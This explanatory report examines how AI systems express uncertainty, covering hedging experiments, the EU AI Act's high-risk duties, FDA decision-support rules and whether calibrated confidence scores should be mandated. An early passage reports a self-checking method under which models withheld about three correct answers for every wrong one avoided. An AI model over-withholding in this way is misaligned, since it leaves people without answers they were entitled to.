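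By the same figures, if a model is right 90% of the time, adding an impersonal hedge to every answer would lower its users' accuracy by about nine percentage points, and a first-person hedge would lower it by about two. These are rough estimates from one experiment, but they show why a hedge that suited a model with 50% accuracy may do harm on a much better one. Because a missed emergency is far worse than an unnecessary search, hedging would be justified at lower levels of doubt when an emergency is possible.

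Withholding an answer altogether does more harm when the answer was right. In the self-checking method described earlier, models withheld roughly three answers for each wrong one they avoided. A patient who gets no answer may call a nurse, give up, or ask a less careful chatbot, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of withheld answers.

People may also stop noticing warnings that appear on every answer, like the general notices on chatbots, but there is little direct evidence for this. Participants in the hedging experiment answered only eight questions, too few to show what happens after hundreds. Microsoft's guidance warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

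Some evidence supports the fear that users will leave for a more confident product. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. Do and Geyer, however, found that people trusted the text with highlighted errors as much as the unmarked text. In both experiments, people gave opinions about a single system and could not choose between a cautious chatbot and a confident one.

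The impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's willingness to use the system (rated at 3.36), but they did less to improve decisions. A company that chose between the two phrasings by customer satisfaction would pick the impersonal one, which protects customers less.

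## What do the rules in these sectors require?

For certain uses in finance, medicine and education, the accuracy and oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act require a system's maker to disclose the system's general accuracy. They don't require a model to state its confidence in each answer, so they leave that choice to companies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether it regulates software that advises doctors depends partly on whether the doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation. A bank or hospital could follow these rules and still not know which answers are likely to be wrong.

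### Which uses are high-risk in the European Union?

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and, among those it allows, places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes one route into this category through product safety law, which covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. AI in a medical device is high-risk by this route if an independent body has to assess the device before sale.

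The other route is the list of uses in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of uses on the list and similar ones that aren't.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Judging whether a person is likely to repay a mortgage | Helping the person fill in the application |
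| Insurance | Assessing a person's risk for life or health insurance | Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid |
| Education | Marking tests that count towards a final grade | Giving feedback on practice exercises |

Annex III also covers systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Most other medical AI becomes high-risk only as part of a regulated device.

Software outside these categories can still make costly mistakes. In the Commission's view, software that tells loan applicants how a particular answer would affect their chance of approval isn't high-risk, as long as it takes no part in the credit assessment. If it is wrong, someone who would have got the loan may never apply. A chatbot that misstates the limit on a tax-free savings account, as ChatGPT and Copilot did in the Which? test, isn't assessing credit either.

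In education, whether software counts as high-risk depends on how its marks are used. GPT-4 gave feedback on a mock exam in Munich, which would count as learning support under the draft guidelines. If the lecturers had used the same software to set final grades, it would be high-risk, even with the same error rate. The Commission also counts a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports when deciding grades, even if it mainly gives feedback. Software that students choose to use on their own is not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

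Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose its maker intends, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. For the same reason, a general chatbot is normally not high-risk. But if a company builds a general model into a system for scoring loan applicants, the Commission treats the combination as a single high-risk system.

These examples aren't law. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

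### What must the maker disclose?

*Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Its maker must state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. Under *Article 13* on the European Commission's website, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions are for the "deployer", the bank, school or hospital that uses the system. Article 13 doesn't require anyone to show them to the borrower, pupil or patient.

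An overall accuracy figure is useful, but less so than a good confidence score for each answer. In the worked example with 1,000 answers, knowing the overall accuracy halved the cost of trusting everything, and a calibrated score on each answer brought it down much further, to 7,200. The Act requires makers to disclose overall accuracy but lets them choose whether to provide calibrated scores.

Detailed instructions can sometimes achieve the second saving too. Suppose the 200 doubtful answers in the example all come from handwritten documents, and the instructions list the accuracy as 54% for handwriting and 99% for everything else. The bank can send all handwritten documents to its staff and pay the same 7,200, without needing a score for any answer. If the doubtful answers are scattered among documents that look alike, the bank can't use the instructions to find them.

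A lawyer could still argue that some systems need confidence scores. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under *Article 14* on the European Commission's website, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial compliance guide, lists a "confidence indication" among the evidence a reviewer would look for. The argument is reasonable where people can't interpret an output properly without knowing how uncertain it is. But none of the three articles mentions confidence scores or calibration, and the duties don't apply yet, so the argument is untested.

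Article 14 does mention automation bias. The maker must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this tendency in a law. Awareness alone may not help much, since ChatGPT's errors misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

The Act also doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate or which metrics a maker should use. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) argues that useful general criteria are inherently hard to derive because high-risk systems use so many techniques for so many purposes. Under the current text, a maker could report accuracy alone, without the expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC or Brier score.

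### When do the European duties begin?

Articles 13, 14 and 15 don't yet apply to any of these uses. They were due to cover the Annex III list from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. National Law Review reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July. The duties for credit, insurance and education will start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, though existing medical device law still applies.

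Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a system follows the EU's official standards, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

Article 50 of the Act was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). It requires disclosure when people are interacting with AI, but the disclosure doesn't have to cover accuracy.

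### Software for doctors in the United States

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must also support a health professional's decision instead of directing it, and allow the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently.

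Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the last condition, which is meant to keep doctors from relying primarily on the software. A confidence score wouldn't satisfy this condition, because a doctor who reads "pneumonia, 92%" has nothing to check. The doctor can judge whether the conclusion follows if the software shows the relevant guideline and the patient's test results. Faegre Drinker (2026) says the latest guidance puts more emphasis on transparency and independent review to protect against automation bias.

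This approach works only if doctors review the basis for a recommendation. The experiment on citations suggests that a recommendation could meet the condition and still mislead a doctor who takes a link as proof.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance is final, but FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes. The conditions themselves come from the statute.

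*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the January changes as promoting innovation in AI, although the guidance didn't specifically mention AI. The four conditions contain no exception for generative AI, so a language model that advises doctors must meet them like any other software.

The FDA also decided to relax enforcement for certain software that gives a doctor a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). After the experiment with American radiologists, a regulator can't assume that showing a list of alternatives makes a doctor more careful, even though a single recommendation hides the doubt between those alternatives.

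The exclusion covers only software for professionals. Decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. As in Europe, much depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general chatbot's maker can argue that it didn't design the product for diagnosis.

### The same wrong answer from three products

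Suppose a woman in the EU has a blood test for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and the result is 52 mmol/mol. Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 48 or above, often after a second test. She asks three products about the result, and each tells her it is normal without expressing any doubt.

The first product is her bank's assistant. She is applying for a mortgage with life insurance that would repay the loan if she died, and the form asks whether she has diabetes. She relies on the answer and writes "no", which could later lead the insurer to dispute a claim. If the assistant only helps customers complete the form, it probably isn't high-risk, by analogy with the Commission's example of support for credit applicants. It would then only have to make clear that it is an AI.

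The requirements are different if the system also assesses her risk for the insurer. The Commission counts this kind of insurance as life insurance, so from December 2027 the system's maker will have to declare its accuracy and design it for human oversight. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the organisation using the system must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before using it.

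The second product is a certified medical device that interprets blood tests. From August 2028, its instructions will have to state its accuracy and describe circumstances that affect that accuracy. For example, HbA1c can be misleading in people with some kinds of anaemia, so a maker that knows its software handles these cases badly would have to tell the clinic. This warning would help a doctor who knows the woman is anaemic, but it wouldn't reveal that the software had misread an ordinary result.

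The third is a general chatbot. If its maker doesn't intend it for medical use, none of the high-risk duties apply. The Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, but these don't require the chatbot to show her how likely its answer is to be right.

| Product | Main AI Act duties in December 2026 | Articles 13 to 15 apply from | Confidence in this answer explicitly required |
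|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's assistant, help with the form | Disclose that it is an AI | Never | No |
| Bank's system, insurance assessment | Disclose that it is an AI, if customers talk to it | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Certified medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 | No |
| General chatbot | Disclose that it is an AI | Never | No |

Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act don't cover the bank's form-filling assistant or the general chatbot, even though people can easily consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. Other laws may apply. Banks and insurers have to follow financial regulation, and all three companies have to follow consumer law.

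### Can a disclaimer meet these duties?

A notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't satisfy Article 15, because it gives neither a level of accuracy nor a metric. It also does little to meet Article 14, because it doesn't help a reviewer interpret a particular output. A notice that the user is talking to an AI can satisfy only the disclosure duty in Article 50.

Disclaimers may have more influence on whether the high-risk duties apply at all. The European categories depend on intended purpose, so terms of service that disclaim medical use, like those OpenAI cited after the bromism case, support the argument that a chatbot isn't high-risk, even though they don't change the answer a patient receives.

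A company can't avoid the high-risk category just by ruling out a use in its terms. The Act's definition of intended purpose also covers advertising and sales material, so if a company promotes a chatbot as a way to decide whether to go to hospital, a contrary sentence in its terms is weak evidence of what it intends. For credit scoring, the Commission expects a maker who wants to stay outside the category to show that the system is only for non-essential services, such as premium credit cards. The Commission also says that requiring a person to be involved doesn't by itself make a system low-risk, so merely telling users to "always consult a professional" is unlikely to be enough.

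The American exclusion has a similar effect. A message telling doctors to use their own judgement does not let them review the basis for a recommendation, so it seems unlikely to meet the fourth condition without further information.

Each country's contract, consumer and negligence law determines whether a disclaimer protects a company from a customer's lawsuit.

### Should the law require confidence scores?

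The best argument for a legal requirement is that companies have little commercial reason to report uncertainty unless their competitors do too. Most of the influential tests don't reward models for expressing doubt, and some users may prefer a product that sounds sure. A rule that covered every company would keep cautious products from losing customers to ones that sound more certain.

An inspector could also check whether a company's scores are accurate. Suppose a company claims that the answers its model marks as 99% certain are right 99% of the time. The inspector picks 200 of these answers at random, has experts grade them, and fails the system if more than four are wrong. If the claim is true, the system has about a 5% chance of failing by bad luck. If only 95% of the answers are right, it has less than a 3% chance of passing. Running this test separately in 20 medical specialties would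 take 4,000 graded answers, which is expensive but feasible for a large company. The inspector would need to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

The main argument against requiring companies to display confidence scores is that many current scores are unreliable. Such a law would have added a high confidence rating to each of the 23 missed psychiatric emergencies, giving false reassurance.

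A badly written rule could also produce numbers that are accurate but useless. If the law set only a maximum ECE, the maker of a system with 90% accuracy could comply by printing "90%" beside every answer. This would add nothing to the overall accuracy figure that Article 15 already requires makers of high-risk systems to declare. Also requiring a minimum AUROC would rule out this tactic, but a maker could raise its AUROC by testing on a mixture of very easy and very hard questions, so the regulator would have to control the test questions as well as the metric.

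Some answers also don't suit a single number. It may be more useful to tell a patient which test reading would mean an emergency, or a pupil which step to check. A company that had to display a score might treat that as enough and put less effort into such advice. There is little reason to think scores would make up for the loss, since the displays Villavicencio and colleagues tested with users didn't improve their decisions.

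On balance, the case for requiring tests of confidence scores is stronger than the case for requiring their display. Regulators could require makers of high-risk systems to measure how well the scores are calibrated and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, using the kinds of cases the system will handle. The deployer would receive the results, and nobody would be allowed to show customers a score that had failed. A bank could then use a score that had passed to send doubtful cases to its staff, even if customers never saw it.

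Article 15 seems to leave room for this, because it doesn't specify the accuracy metrics and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring performance. Most of the technical standards are unfinished, so their writers could still include calibration and discrimination before the duties begin in December 2027. Such standards would cover the bank's insurance assessment and later the medical device, but not the general chatbot that told the woman her blood sugar was normal.
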